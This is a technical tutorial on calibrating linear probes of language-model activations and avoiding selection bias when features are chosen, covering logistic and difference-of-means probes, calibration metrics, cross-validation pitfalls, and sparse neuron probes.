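# Calibrating linear probes on known-answer questions and avoiding overfitting when features are selected

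## How a linear probe turns activations into a yes/no answer

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a yes/no answer from a language model's internal numbers (its activations) rather than from the text the model writes. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model carries about its input, such as whether a statement is true or whether a sentence is grammatical. The probe's answer is called the *readout*.

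To build a probe, a researcher needs *known-answer questions*, whose correct answers she already has. She uses some to fit the probe and others to check it. She then often applies the probe to *target questions*, which have no labels. For example, Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, fitted probes on questions such as whether humans can get bruises, then applied them to questions about whether the model itself is conscious. Nobody can check whether a readout on a target question is right, so all the trust in it has to come from the known-answer questions. There may be only a hundred of those, while the probe has thousands of weights to fit, and this mismatch causes many of the problems with probes.

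### From a question to a readout

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a question of 30 tokens produces 960 activations and nearly four million numbers. A probe normally uses only one of the 960, so someone has to choose a layer and a token position.

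Probes usually read activations at the last token. In these models information flows only forwards along the text, so only the last position can draw on the whole question. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use it for this reason in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested which positions affect the output. They ran a model on a prompt ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Then they replaced its activations, one layer and position at a time, with those from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One cluster of activations that moved the output was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. The full stop was the better place to probe. At the last word, the main variation in the data sometimes reflected the word itself,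 so statements ending in "China" bunched together whether or not they were true.

The layer to probe is harder to choose in advance. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer and found that simple facts about cities became almost perfectly separable in early to middle layers, while arithmetic became so only in much later ones.

The researcher puts the question into the model's usual chat format, runs the model, and saves the activation h at the chosen layer and position. The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score, z = w·h + b. If z exceeds a threshold, the readout is yes. The model's written answer comes instead from the *logit margin*, which is its output score for "yes" minus its output score for "no", so the readout and the written answer can disagree.

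### Two ways to find the weights

Most probes use logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Fitting means choosing w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no, the quantity to minimise over n questions is

−(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

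The first part penalizes confident mistakes. The second is the *ridge* (or L2) penalty, which grows with the squared size of the weights and discourages the probe from relying heavily on any one coordinate. The researcher also has to choose λ. The probes in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) use a value tuned on a separate development set, whereas Kaiser and Enderby set it to 1. The penalty treats all weights alike, so the units of the coordinates matter, and many researchers first rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

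The alternative involves no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the yes questions, average those of the no questions, and subtract:

v = mean(yes) − mean(no)

The score is then v·h. This is the *difference-of-means* probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe. They argue that it can find the truth direction in activation space when logistic regression does not. Suppose truth lies along one direction and topic along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel the variation in topic, so they no longer point along the truth direction. The difference of means does point along it if topic is balanced across the two classes.

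The tilt is useful for classifying more questions of the same sort, so Marks and Tegmark restore it for that purpose by using Σ⁻¹v as the weights, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. This is Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, from 1936. The correction needs plenty of data. With 100 questions and 4,096 coordinates, Σ has no inverse, so the researcher has to add a penalty or give up on the correction.

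Which probe is better depends on what it is for. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations to make the model treat false statements as true. The difference of means learnt from city statements achieved 77% of the full effect and logistic regression achieved 13%, though the two classified about equally well. This gap matters for steering a model or identifying the direction it uses. The evidence is mixed on which probe is better for only reading out an answer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, the two probes ranked answers about equally well except in one style of text, where the difference of means did better in all four models. Kaiser and Enderby found logistic regression substantially more accurate on their known-answer questions.

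### Direction, threshold and probability scale

The formula σ(w·h + b) hides three separate decisions, and known-answer questions can fix each of them.

The direction of w determines the order in which the probe ranks the questions. Multiplying w by a positive number or adding a constant to every score doesn't change this order. The threshold determines which scores count as yes, and choosing it from known answers is *threshold calibration*. The length of w determines how quickly the probabilities approach 0 and 1 as scores move away from the threshold. Adjusting scores until the probabilities match observed frequencies is *probability calibration*. People use "calibration" alone for setting the direction, the threshold or the length, which causes a lot of confusion.

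Logistic regression on full activations fits the direction, threshold and scale together. Kaiser and Enderby's version of the difference-of-means probe fits the direction separately. They compute v, reduce each activation h to the single number v·h, and then fit a one-dimensional logistic regression, p = σ(α + βv·h), in which α and β set the threshold and the scale. Estimating the direction needs far more data than setting the threshold, because a direction in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries and the threshold is one number. A few dozen questions may therefore place the threshold tolerably well even when they are too few to find the direction.

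One can also set a threshold without labels by assuming what share of the answers are yes. Marks and Tegmark did this for a comparison method that prompts the model to judge each statement. They set the threshold so that half of the statements counted as true, which improved results by a few percentage points. This works only if about half of the statements really are true, and nobody can check that for a target question.

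Each decision has its own yardstick. For the direction, it is the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen yes question scores above a randomly chosen no question:

AUC = (pairs in which yes scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / (all yes–no pairs)

An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. AUC does not depend on the threshold. An AUC near 0 means there is a strong signal with the sign reversed. Poulis and colleagues got an AUC of about 0 when they took early-layer probes fitted on plain statements about cities and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" inserted.

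*Accuracy* is the share of questions on which the readout matches the known answer, and it depends on ranking and threshold together.

Probabilities need a third standard. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should turn out correct. For a yes/no probe the natural version is that about 80% of the questions with p near 0.8 have the answer yes. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the shortfall by sorting the questions into bins according to p:

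ECE = Σ (questions in bin / n) · | share of yes in bin − mean p in bin |

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, (1/n) Σ (p − y)², and it requires no bins. Lower is better, but a lower score does not necessarily mean better calibration, because the score also improves when the classifier separates the classes better (*Probability calibration*, in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn).

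The most common way to correct a miscalibrated probe is *Platt scaling*, which leaves the probe unchanged and fits a scale a and a shift c to its scores z on held-out questions, q = σ(a·z + c). *Temperature scaling* fits only the scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, describes it as Platt scaling with the shift set to zero. Temperature scaling cannot correct a misplaced yes/no threshold, because dividing every score by the same positive number never changes a score's sign.

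A well-calibrated probability of 0.8 means that about 80% of similar known-answer questions had the answer yes. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which fits its probability scale on a separate calibration split, cautions that calibration does not make such numbers the model's own degree of belief.

### Eight questions

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A probe scores eight known-answer questions, four whose answer is yes and four whose answer is no.

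| Question | Answer | Score z | p = σ(z) | z − 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | yes | 2.9 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | yes | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Do whales breathe air? | yes | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Does ice float on water? | yes | 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Is Cairo in Peru? | no | 1.6 | 0.83 | −0.25 |
| Is 9 a prime number? | no | 1.3 | 0.79 | −0.55 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | no | 1.0 | 0.73 | −0.85 |
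| Does lead float on water? | no | 0.7 | 0.67 | −1.15 |

In all 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a yes question and a no question, the yes question scores higher, so the AUC is 1. But every score is above zero, so with the threshold at zero the readout is yes for all eight questions and the accuracy is 50%, which is chance level. The probabilities are also poor. They average 0.84 although only half the answers are yes, the ECE with ten equal bins is 0.39, and the Brier score is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from a constant guess of 0.5.

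Moving the threshold to 1.85, halfway between the lowest yes score and the highest no score, raises accuracy to 100%. The AUC stays at 1 because the order of the scores has not changed. If the probabilities are computed from the shifted scores in the last column, the Brier score drops to 0.12. The scale is still wrong, because the probe assigns "Is Paris in France?" a probability of only 0.74 even though it now classifies all of these questions correctly.

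Platt scaling would stretch the scores to fix that, but this sample is too small to determine by how much. Because the eight questions are perfectly separated, a steeper curve always fits them better, and the best value of a is infinite unless a penalty limits it. The 100% is also uncertain, since any threshold between 1.6 and 2.1 gets all eight right, and a ninth question might score 1.8. If Cairo had scored 2.2 instead of 1.6, the AUC would still have been 15/16, or 0.94, but no threshold would have got more than seven right. Real models also produce the all-yes pattern, as a later section on correcting the threshold describes.

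### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

The eight scores were made up, but in practice the researcher has to fit the direction before computing any scores. With few questions and many coordinates, the fit on those questions will look perfect whatever the activations contain.

Suppose n activations are in *general position*, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. Requiring the probe to score exactly +1 on every yes question and −1 on every no question gives n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights in w and the constant b. If n is at most d + 1, general position makes the equations independent, so they have a solution whatever the labels are. Even if the labels were set by coin tosses, some w and b would reproduce them without error.

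A linear probe can separate n points under any labelling if the activations have at least n − 1 dimensions. A hundred questions need 99 dimensions, and Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096. There are 2^100 ways to label the questions, about 10^30, and some probe fits each of them with 100% training accuracy. There are exceptions, such as when two questions have identical activations but opposite labels, or when the ridge penalty is too heavy for the probe to fit the data.

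Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out what happens with more points. In the notation of a short proof by Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, the number of labellings of n points that a probe with N adjustable weights can separate is

C(n, N) = 2 · [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, N−1) ]

where the terms in the bracket are ordinary binomial coefficients and the constant b counts as one of the N weights. For three points in a plane (N = 3) the formula gives 8, which is all of them. For four points it gives 14 out of 16; the two failures put opposite corners of a square in the same class. The fraction falls to exactly one half at n = 2N. A probe on 4,096 coordinates would need 8,194 questions before a random labelling had even odds of defeating it.

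Cover also showed that, with no more training points than dimensions, a perfect fit gives no information about the answer to the next question, because for any new point in general position, some error-free boundary puts it on the yes side and another puts it on the no side. Probes can still work because real classes tend to cluster and fitting methods tend to place the boundary midway between them, two tendencies that his calculation deliberately leaves out. A ridge penalty picks one of the countless perfect boundaries, and if yes and no activations lie in different regions, that boundary will often be a good one. Training accuracy doesn't show whether it is.

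The difference of means can also fit random labels, even though it does no optimisation. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1, and 100 questions are labelled at random, 50 each way. Each activation is part of its own class average, so its score includes its product with itself, which adds about 4,096/50, or 82 points, in the direction of its label. The other 99 activations add noise with a standard deviation of about 13, so each training question lands about six standard deviations on the "correct" side. The effect is weaker in real activations because their coordinates are correlated, but it has the same source.

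### Ranking features one at a time

One response is to give the probe fewer inputs. If a researcher fixes ten coordinates in advance, the probe has 11 weights. By the formula above, it can separate about 3 in 10^17 random labellings of 100 questions, so a perfect fit would be evidence that those coordinates carry information about the answers.

The inputs of a probe are its *features*. They may be activation coordinates, individual neurons, or the outputs of a second network that re-expresses the activation in other terms. The simplest way to choose among them is *univariate ranking*: score each feature alone by how well it separates yes from no, and keep the top k. The crudest score for feature j is the mean difference,

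D(j) = | m₊(j) − m₋(j) |

where m₊ and m₋ are the feature's averages over the yes and the no questions. It favours features that simply have large values. The *F-statistic* corrects for this by dividing the variation between the classes by the variation within them. For two classes of n₊ and n₋ questions, with m the overall average of the feature,

F(j) = [ n₊(m₊ − m)² + n₋(m₋ − m)² ] / s²

where s² is the pooled variance within the classes: add up the squared distances of all questions from their own class average and divide by n − 2. With equal classes this reduces to F = n·D²/(4s²). Take 100 questions and two features. The first has D = 2 and s = 10, the second D = 0.4 and s = 0.5. The mean difference puts the first feature well ahead, but its F is 1, about what pure chance produces, while the second has an F of 16. Some researchers use a similar ratio of between-class to within-class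 variation to choose a layer, though Poulis and colleagues found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks.

Both scores rate each feature separately, so they can miss features that are useless alone but informative together. For example, one feature may carry the signal plus some noise and another the same noise, and neither ranking will find the pair. A more serious problem is that the figure of 3 in 10^17 assumes the features were chosen in advance. Ranking uses the labels, so the figure no longer applies when the ten features are picked from 4,096 by their F-statistics.

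### Held-out questions and cross-validation

The direct remedy is to test the probe on questions that weren't used to build it. Marks and Tegmark fitted on a random 80% of each dataset and tested on the other 20%, while Poulis and colleagues used a 70/30 split. Either split leaves enough test data when there are thousands of statements. But holding out a fifth of 100 questions leaves only 20, and a probe with no signal would get 15 or more of those right by chance about 2% of the time.

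Cross-validation makes better use of a small set of questions. The researcher divides the questions into k folds, fits the probe on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until each fold has been left out once. The result is the average of the k scores. A fold can be as small as a single question, but scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* recommends five or ten folds as a general rule, because single-question folds often give a high-variance estimate. A stratified split keeps the proportion of yes and no about equal in every fold. Everything learnt from data has to be learnt inside the training folds, including the means and standard deviations used for rescaling and the ranking of features. Ranking features on all the questions before splitting inflates the measured accuracy, even on random labels.

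Cross-validation can also be used to set the threshold. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), on probes that detect errors in a model's working, calibrates its threshold on out-of-fold scores, so each question is scored by a probe fitted without it. With k folds, these scores come from k slightly different probes, and scikit-learn warns against using such pooled predictions to estimate how well a classifier generalises.

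A question set may also contain several variants of the same question. For example, it may include "Is it true that humans can get bruises?", its negation, and versions about language models. If one variant is in the training set and another is in the test fold, the probe can score well by detecting their shared topic. A *grouped split* keeps all variants of a question on the same side. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for instance, uses five folds and keeps trials that share a passage in the same fold.

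The last way test data can leak into a probe's score is through choices made using that data. Suppose someone tests a probe on the same 20 held-out questions at each of 32 layers and reports the best score. If no layer carried any signal and the layers behaved independently, there would be a 49% chance that at least one reached 75%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true chance is lower, but the best of many noisy scores still overstates accuracy on average. *Selection bias* is this inflation of measured accuracy when the test items also helped to choose the features, the layer or the settings.

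*Nested cross-validation* removes it by moving every choice into a second, inner loop. With 100 questions, the outer loop sets aside 20. The inner loop runs five-fold cross-validation on the other 80 for each combination of, say, three layers and three values of k, fitting on 64 questions and comparing on 16 each time. The winning combination is refitted on all 80 and tested once on the 20 outer questions. Five rounds take 230 fits. The winning layer and features may well differ between rounds, so the final figure measures the whole procedure and not any one probe. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) traces the method to papers of 2003 and 2006 on small datasets.

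The extra loop is not always worth it when the goal is to choose an algorithm. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared nested with ordinary "flat" cross-validation for 12 algorithms on 115 yes/no datasets. The flat version generally led to a classifier about as good, provided the algorithms had few settings to tune. But they acknowledge that its accuracy estimate is biased, and a probe's user needs to know the accuracy itself. Choosing features from thousands of coordinates also involves far more options than tuning a few settings. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), which describes a tool that combines nested cross-validation with feature selection, cites experiments in which the inflation was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, and in which nesting removed it but made the estimate noisier.

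## Choosing features before splitting the data: high accuracy on random labels

Ranking features before splitting the data can produce near-perfect accuracy on random labels. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) shows this with a simulation of 50 samples, each with 5,000 random predictors and a label unrelated to them. The simulation keeps the 100 predictors that correlate best with the labels, then cross-validates a classifier on those 100 alone. No classifier can predict such labels, so the true error on new samples is 50%. The lecture slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* use the same example and report a cross-validated error of zero.

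The leak in this simulation comes entirely from the feature ranking, which used the labels of all 50 samples. The classifier never trains on the samples used to test it.

### Where the accuracy comes from

With labels coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, a feature unrelated to n labels will still correlate with them by chance. These correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.14 for 50 samples. At that sample size, a single random feature will rarely have a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction, but about 170 out of 5,000 such features will.

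The largest of d such correlations is roughly

r_max ≈ √(2 ln d / n)

With d = 5,000 and n = 50, this gives √(2 × 8.52 / 50) = 0.58. The formula slightly overestimates the maximum for samples this small. The exact distribution gives a typical maximum nearer 0.51, which corresponds to an F-statistic of about 17. The F of 16 in the earlier two-feature example would have been good evidence if the researcher had tested only those two features, but chance alone typically produces a value about that large when the researcher picks the best of 5,000.

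The 100 predictors that survive the ranking all have correlations above about 0.33 in absolute value, with an average of about 0.37. A correlation is roughly the average, over the samples, of the label times the standardised feature value. If that average is 0.37 over all 50 samples, it will also be about 0.37 over any five that cross-validation holds out. The held-out samples show the same chance correlation because they were also used to pick the features.

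A shift of 0.37 standard deviations is small for one feature, but a probe adds up 100 of them. If the probe flips the sign of the negatively correlated features and sums all 100, the total for a held-out sample moves by about 100 × 0.37 = 37 towards the sample's own label. The random parts of the features mostly cancel, leaving noise with a standard deviation of about 9. The held-out sample is therefore about four standard deviations on the correct side, and the probe gets about one in 30,000 wrong. For a new sample that was not used in the ranking, the expected shift is zero and the probe does no better than chance.

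With k kept features and an average correlation of r̄, the apparent accuracy of this simple probe is

Φ( √k · r̄ / √(1 − r̄²) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula is handy for checking published figures. *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of Stanford course notes that refers readers to the textbook, describes a variant with 200 people, 1,000 random genes and the best 20 kept, and gives a cross-validated error of 3%. But the average chance correlation among those 20 genes is only about 0.19, which implies an error of around 20%. The 3% would fit the textbook's design of 50 samples and 5,000 predictors much better, so the notes may have combined a figure from one design with the numbers of another. Either way the estimate is far below the true 50%.

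### Fifty questions and one layer

The simulation applies to probing if the samples are 50 yes/no questions and the predictors are the 4,096 coordinates of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The formula for the largest chance correlation again gives 0.58. Someone who set the 50 answers by tossing a coin, ranked the coordinates using all 50 questions and cross-validated a probe on the best 100 coordinates would wrongly conclude that the layer encodes the coin tosses.

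The table shows how this changes with more questions. Every row uses the best 100 of 4,096 independent coordinates, none of which carries any signal, so the true accuracy is always 50%.

| Questions | Largest chance correlation (formula) | Average among the best 100 | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.37 | over 99% |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 64% |

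Even with a thousand questions, which is a large set for this kind of work, choosing features before splitting the data produces 80% accuracy on random labels. That may be more dangerous than the 99% in the first row, because 99% on a hard question makes people suspicious, whereas 80% seems plausible for a moderately good probe.

The formula depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so adding features raises its value slowly. Pooling all 32 layers gives 131,072 coordinates but raises the value for 50 questions only from 0.58 to 0.69. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the value.

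Real activations should inflate accuracy less than the table shows, because their coordinates correlate with each other. This correlation leaves fewer than 4,096 independent chances for a coordinate to match the labels by accident, and the noise in the 100 kept coordinates cancels less completely. The size of the difference is hard to predict, but running the whole procedure on shuffled labels measures the inflation directly, as a later section shows.

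### Ranking inside each fold

The researcher can fix this by treating the ranking as part of the fitting. She splits the 50 questions into five folds, each with five questions whose answer is yes and five whose answer is no. For each fold, she ranks all 4,096 coordinates from scratch on the other 40 questions and keeps the best 100.

On random labels, the kept coordinates have an average correlation of about 0.41 with the 40 training labels, which is higher than before because there are fewer questions. Their average correlation with the labels of the other ten questions is zero, so the expected accuracy on those questions is 50%. *K-fold cross-validation* also reports an error close to 50% when the selection happens inside each fold.

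Accuracy on a single run varies around 50% by chance. With 50 coin tosses as guesses, anything between 36% and 64% correct is unremarkable. An accuracy of 60% from the correct procedure is therefore weak evidence of a signal, even though it contains no selection bias.

The procedure also produces five lists of coordinates, one for each fold. A coordinate that recurs across lists doesn't necessarily reflect a real pattern, because we should expect some overlap from noise too. Any two training sets here share 30 of their 40 questions, so a coordinate with a strong accidental correlation in one will often have it in the other.

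### The same mistake on real measurements

In a simulation without signal, the accuracy should obviously be 50%. Real data may contain some signal, and selecting features before splitting then exaggerates it. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) measured the size of this exaggeration in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. They used a few dozen tissue samples, each with activity measurements for thousands of genes, so their data had far more features than samples, as a probing dataset does. Several groups had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify such samples almost without error.

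For one comparison, they built Fisher's linear discriminant by forward selection, at each step adding the gene that gave the lowest leave-one-out error (one sample per fold). They then estimated the error again with ten folds, repeating the gene selection inside each one.

| Data | Samples | Genes | Error with selection outside the folds | Error with selection inside the folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
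| Colon, tumour or normal | 62 | 2,000 | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia, two types | 72 | 7,129 | 0% | about 5% |

The uncorrected figures are for three genes, while the corrected error for the colon data is for more than seven. Even the corrected figures may be slightly too good, because Ambroise and McLachlan first used all the samples and their labels to cut each dataset to 400 genes, to save computing time. They acknowledge this bias and expect it to be small.

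The genes did carry information. The 15% error is well below the 35% error from calling every colon sample a tumour, since 40 of the 62 are tumours. But it does not support the claim that a handful of genes could classify the samples almost perfectly.

In a second experiment, Ambroise and McLachlan compared these estimates with an independent test. They split the colon samples in half 50 times, selecting genes on one half and testing on the other. They used a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples, and repeatedly deleted the genes with the least weight. The test error never fell below 17.5%, and cross-validation with selection inside the folds gave a similar error on average. Deleting genes barely improved accuracy, although the error didn't rise sharply until fewer than about 64 genes remained. A probe may therefore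 not need feature selection if accuracy is the only goal.

Then they shuffled the colon labels 20 times and ran the whole procedure on data that contained no signal. With selection outside the folds, leave-one-out gave an error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. With selection inside the folds, the error was between 40% and 45%. That is the right result for these data, because a classifier that ignores the genes and predicts "tumour" as often as tumours occur would be wrong about 46% of the time, not 50%.

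Ambroise and McLachlan also found that the selection bias almost vanished when they removed six of the colon samples with doubtful labels. They warn that this result is not reassuring, because a dataset without its difficult cases will give a low error for almost any choice of genes. Dropping known-answer questions that are hard for a probe to classify would have the same effect.

Drawing many random splits does not help if the features were selected first. One group whose results were re-examined had averaged its test error over 200 random splits, but it had already chosen the genes using all the samples, so every test set had influenced the choice.

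The bias also distorts comparisons between methods. *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* gives an example from breast cancer research, where a team picked 70 of 4,918 genes by their correlation with the outcomes of 78 patients and built a classifier from the class averages, much like a difference-of-means probe. In a logistic regression that combined the classifier's predictions for those same patients with six ordinary clinical measures, such as age and tumour size, the predictions had a coefficient of 4.1 and seemed to dominate. The coefficient was only 1.5 when each patient's prediction came from a classifier whose genes were selected and whose averages were computed without that patient's data. It was still statistically significant, but one of the clinical measures now had a slightly larger coefficient. Comparing a probe that uses preselected features with the model's own written answers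 would favour the probe in the same way, because the written answers are not fitted to the labels.

People have known about this error for more than twenty years but have continued to make it. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* describes it as well known and lists nine publications whose results contain it.

### Is screening without labels harmless?

People often reply that filtering features on the whole dataset should be safe as long as the filter ignores the labels. The textbook makes the same exception, and gives the example of keeping the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance across all 50 samples before starting cross-validation.

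The reply is correct for random labels. If coin tosses determine the labels, a filter that doesn't use them selects the same features whatever the labels are. Each held-out label is then still a coin toss given everything used to train the probe, so the expected accuracy is exactly 50%.

Selecting features without using the labels, before splitting the data, can still give the wrong accuracy when there is a signal. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, quote the textbook's exception allowing this and construct three cases where it fails. In one, which uses a variance filter, they generated up to 1,000 features, made four of them larger than the rest, kept the eight with the highest variance across training and test samples together, and fitted a linear regression. The measured error was *higher* than the true error on new samples.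 A feature can have high variance in the whole dataset because a test sample happens to have an extreme value on it, and a badly estimated weight causes the largest errors at extreme values. The test samples were therefore harder to predict than new samples. In some settings the estimate was so pessimistic that a researcher would have rejected the regression and always predicted zero, although the regression did better on new data.

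In another of their examples, the bias goes in the opposite direction. Each sample belongs to one of 20 categories, and the preprocessing groups together as "rare" any category that appears only once in the whole dataset. The preprocessing has already counted a held-out sample, so its category needs only one other appearance to avoid being labeled rare, whereas a new sample's category needs two. With 20 training samples and no noise, their formulas give a leave-one-out error of 0.36 when the true error is 0.72. In a larger version of this example, the sign of the bias depended on the amount of noise and the number of test samples.

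Their third case, rescaling every feature to unit variance before the split, is the closest to everyday probing. This rescaling biased the estimate for a penalized regression, and the bias was upward when there were few features.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to probes. All three cases are regressions with squared error, not yes/no classifications, and Moscovich and Rosset call for more research on how large the effect is in practice. In one of their examples, the variance filter's bias grows without limit as features are added, but the variance of the quantity to predict grows too, and the bias is only about 1/n of the total error, or 2% for 50 samples. I don't expect rescaling on the full dataset to make a useless probe look accurate, as label-based ranking does.

 

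The fix takes very little effort, because standard software such as scikit-learn's pipelines can automatically confine every preprocessing step to the training folds. Yet Moscovich and Rosset found that, of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated prediction over a year and a half, seven had still preprocessed the whole dataset first.

### Why leave-one-out can score below chance

A researcher who keeps every step inside the folds may instead get an accuracy well below 50% on random labels. This happens most easily with leave-one-out cross-validation, which looks attractive for small question sets because it keeps nearly all the data for training.

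Suppose a probe is tested on 50 questions, 25 with the answer yes and 25 with the answer no, by holding out one question at a time and training on the rest. The activations contain no signal. When a yes question is held out, the training set has 24 yes and 25 no answers, so the probe leans towards no, which is wrong for the held-out question. When a no question is held out, the probe leans towards yes, which is also wrong. A classifier that always gives the majority answer of its training set scores 0 out of 50.

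Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this distributional bias. With N questions, the share of yes answers in the training set differs by only 1/(N − 1) between holding out a yes and holding out a no, which is 2 percentage points here. But the shift always goes against the held-out answer, and AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a tiny shift can matter if nothing else separates the questions. On random data, ridge-penalized logistic regression had an average leave-one-out AUC of 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. Random forests and nearest neighbours, which are less affected, averaged 0.48.

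For a fixed probe on a separate test set, an AUC far below 0.5 indicates a real signal with its sign reversed. But when the AUC pools scores from many leave-one-out fits, a low value may mean there is no signal, and flipping the sign would make an artefact look like a discovery. Austin and colleagues show an extreme case with a dummy predictor that ignores the features and outputs the negative of the average training label. It achieves a leave-one-out AUC of 1 on any yes/no dataset.

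The bias also tends to make leave-one-out select a ridge penalty λ that is too small, because a larger penalty pulls the probe's outputs closer to the average training label, where the shift does the most harm.

The bias has little effect on a probe with a strong signal. On 49 public datasets, Austin and colleagues found that correcting the bias raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81, with most of the gain on the harder tasks. In four reanalyses of published medical classifiers, the gain was about 0.02 or less.

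The fix is to keep the proportion of yes answers the same in every training set. For the 50 questions above, folds of five yes and five no questions do this exactly, as does leaving out one yes and one no at a time. When the numbers don't divide evenly, Austin and colleagues leave out one question and also drop a random training question with the opposite answer. With this correction, logistic regression on random data returned to an AUC of about 0.5.

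The same effect can occur within a topic even when the folds are balanced. Suppose a large dataset contains ten statements about Peru, five true and five false, and a random split puts all five true ones and three false ones in the training set. The probe may learn that statements about Peru tend to be true, but the two left for testing are both false. Keeping all statements about a topic in the same fold prevents this.

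## Ranking neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents one at a time

Ranking features inside the training folds stops the leak, but the ranking can still pick poor features. A *sparse probe* is a linear probe that uses only a few features. Researchers may use one to reduce overfitting, since it has fewer weights to fit, or to learn which parts of the model carry the answer. They usually build it by fitting an ordinary probe to the top k features from a univariate ranking.

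### Six ways to choose k neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) fitted sparse probes for more than 100 yes/no properties of text, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a name belongs to an athlete. They used seven models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Gurnee and colleagues used *neurons* as features, meaning the numbers inside a layer's feed-forward block just after its nonlinear function. Ranking features one at a time makes sense only if individual features mean something. Most probes use a layer's output, which has no preferred axes, because one could rotate it and adjust the weights applied to it without changing what the model computes. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron is more likely to correspond to a recognizable property. They checked this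 on two-word phrases such as "social security". In early layers, the 50 best neurons identified the phrases better than the 50 best directions in a random mixture of the same neurons.

The largest of the seven models has 16,384 neurons per layer, which gives about 10^29 ways to choose eight of them. That is too many to try, so Gurnee and colleagues describe six shortcuts. Mean difference and the F-statistic, both explained earlier, score each neuron separately. So does *mutual information*, which measures how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It can therefore also detect a neuron that takes middle values for yes and extreme values for no.

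The other three methods evaluate neurons together. *L1 selection* fits a logistic regression to all the neurons with a penalty on the weights' absolute values, λΣ|w_j|, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and then ranks neurons by weight. *Adaptive thresholding* fits a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, refits, and repeats. *Optimal sparse probing* searches for the best set of k neurons and, given enough time, can prove that the set is optimal.

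The table gives F1 scores for every method except adaptive thresholding. F1 is 2·precision·recall/(precision + recall), where precision is the share of yes readouts that are right and recall is the share of true yes cases that the probe reads as yes.

| Method | F1, one neuron | F1, four neurons | F1, eight neurons | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
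| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 selection | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

The simplest method does about as well as any other with one neuron and is less than two points behind the best with eight, while using a small fraction of the computation. The scores for random neurons are harder to interpret because F1 has no fixed chance level. A probe that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.33 if a fifth of the cases are yes, and 0.67 if half are.

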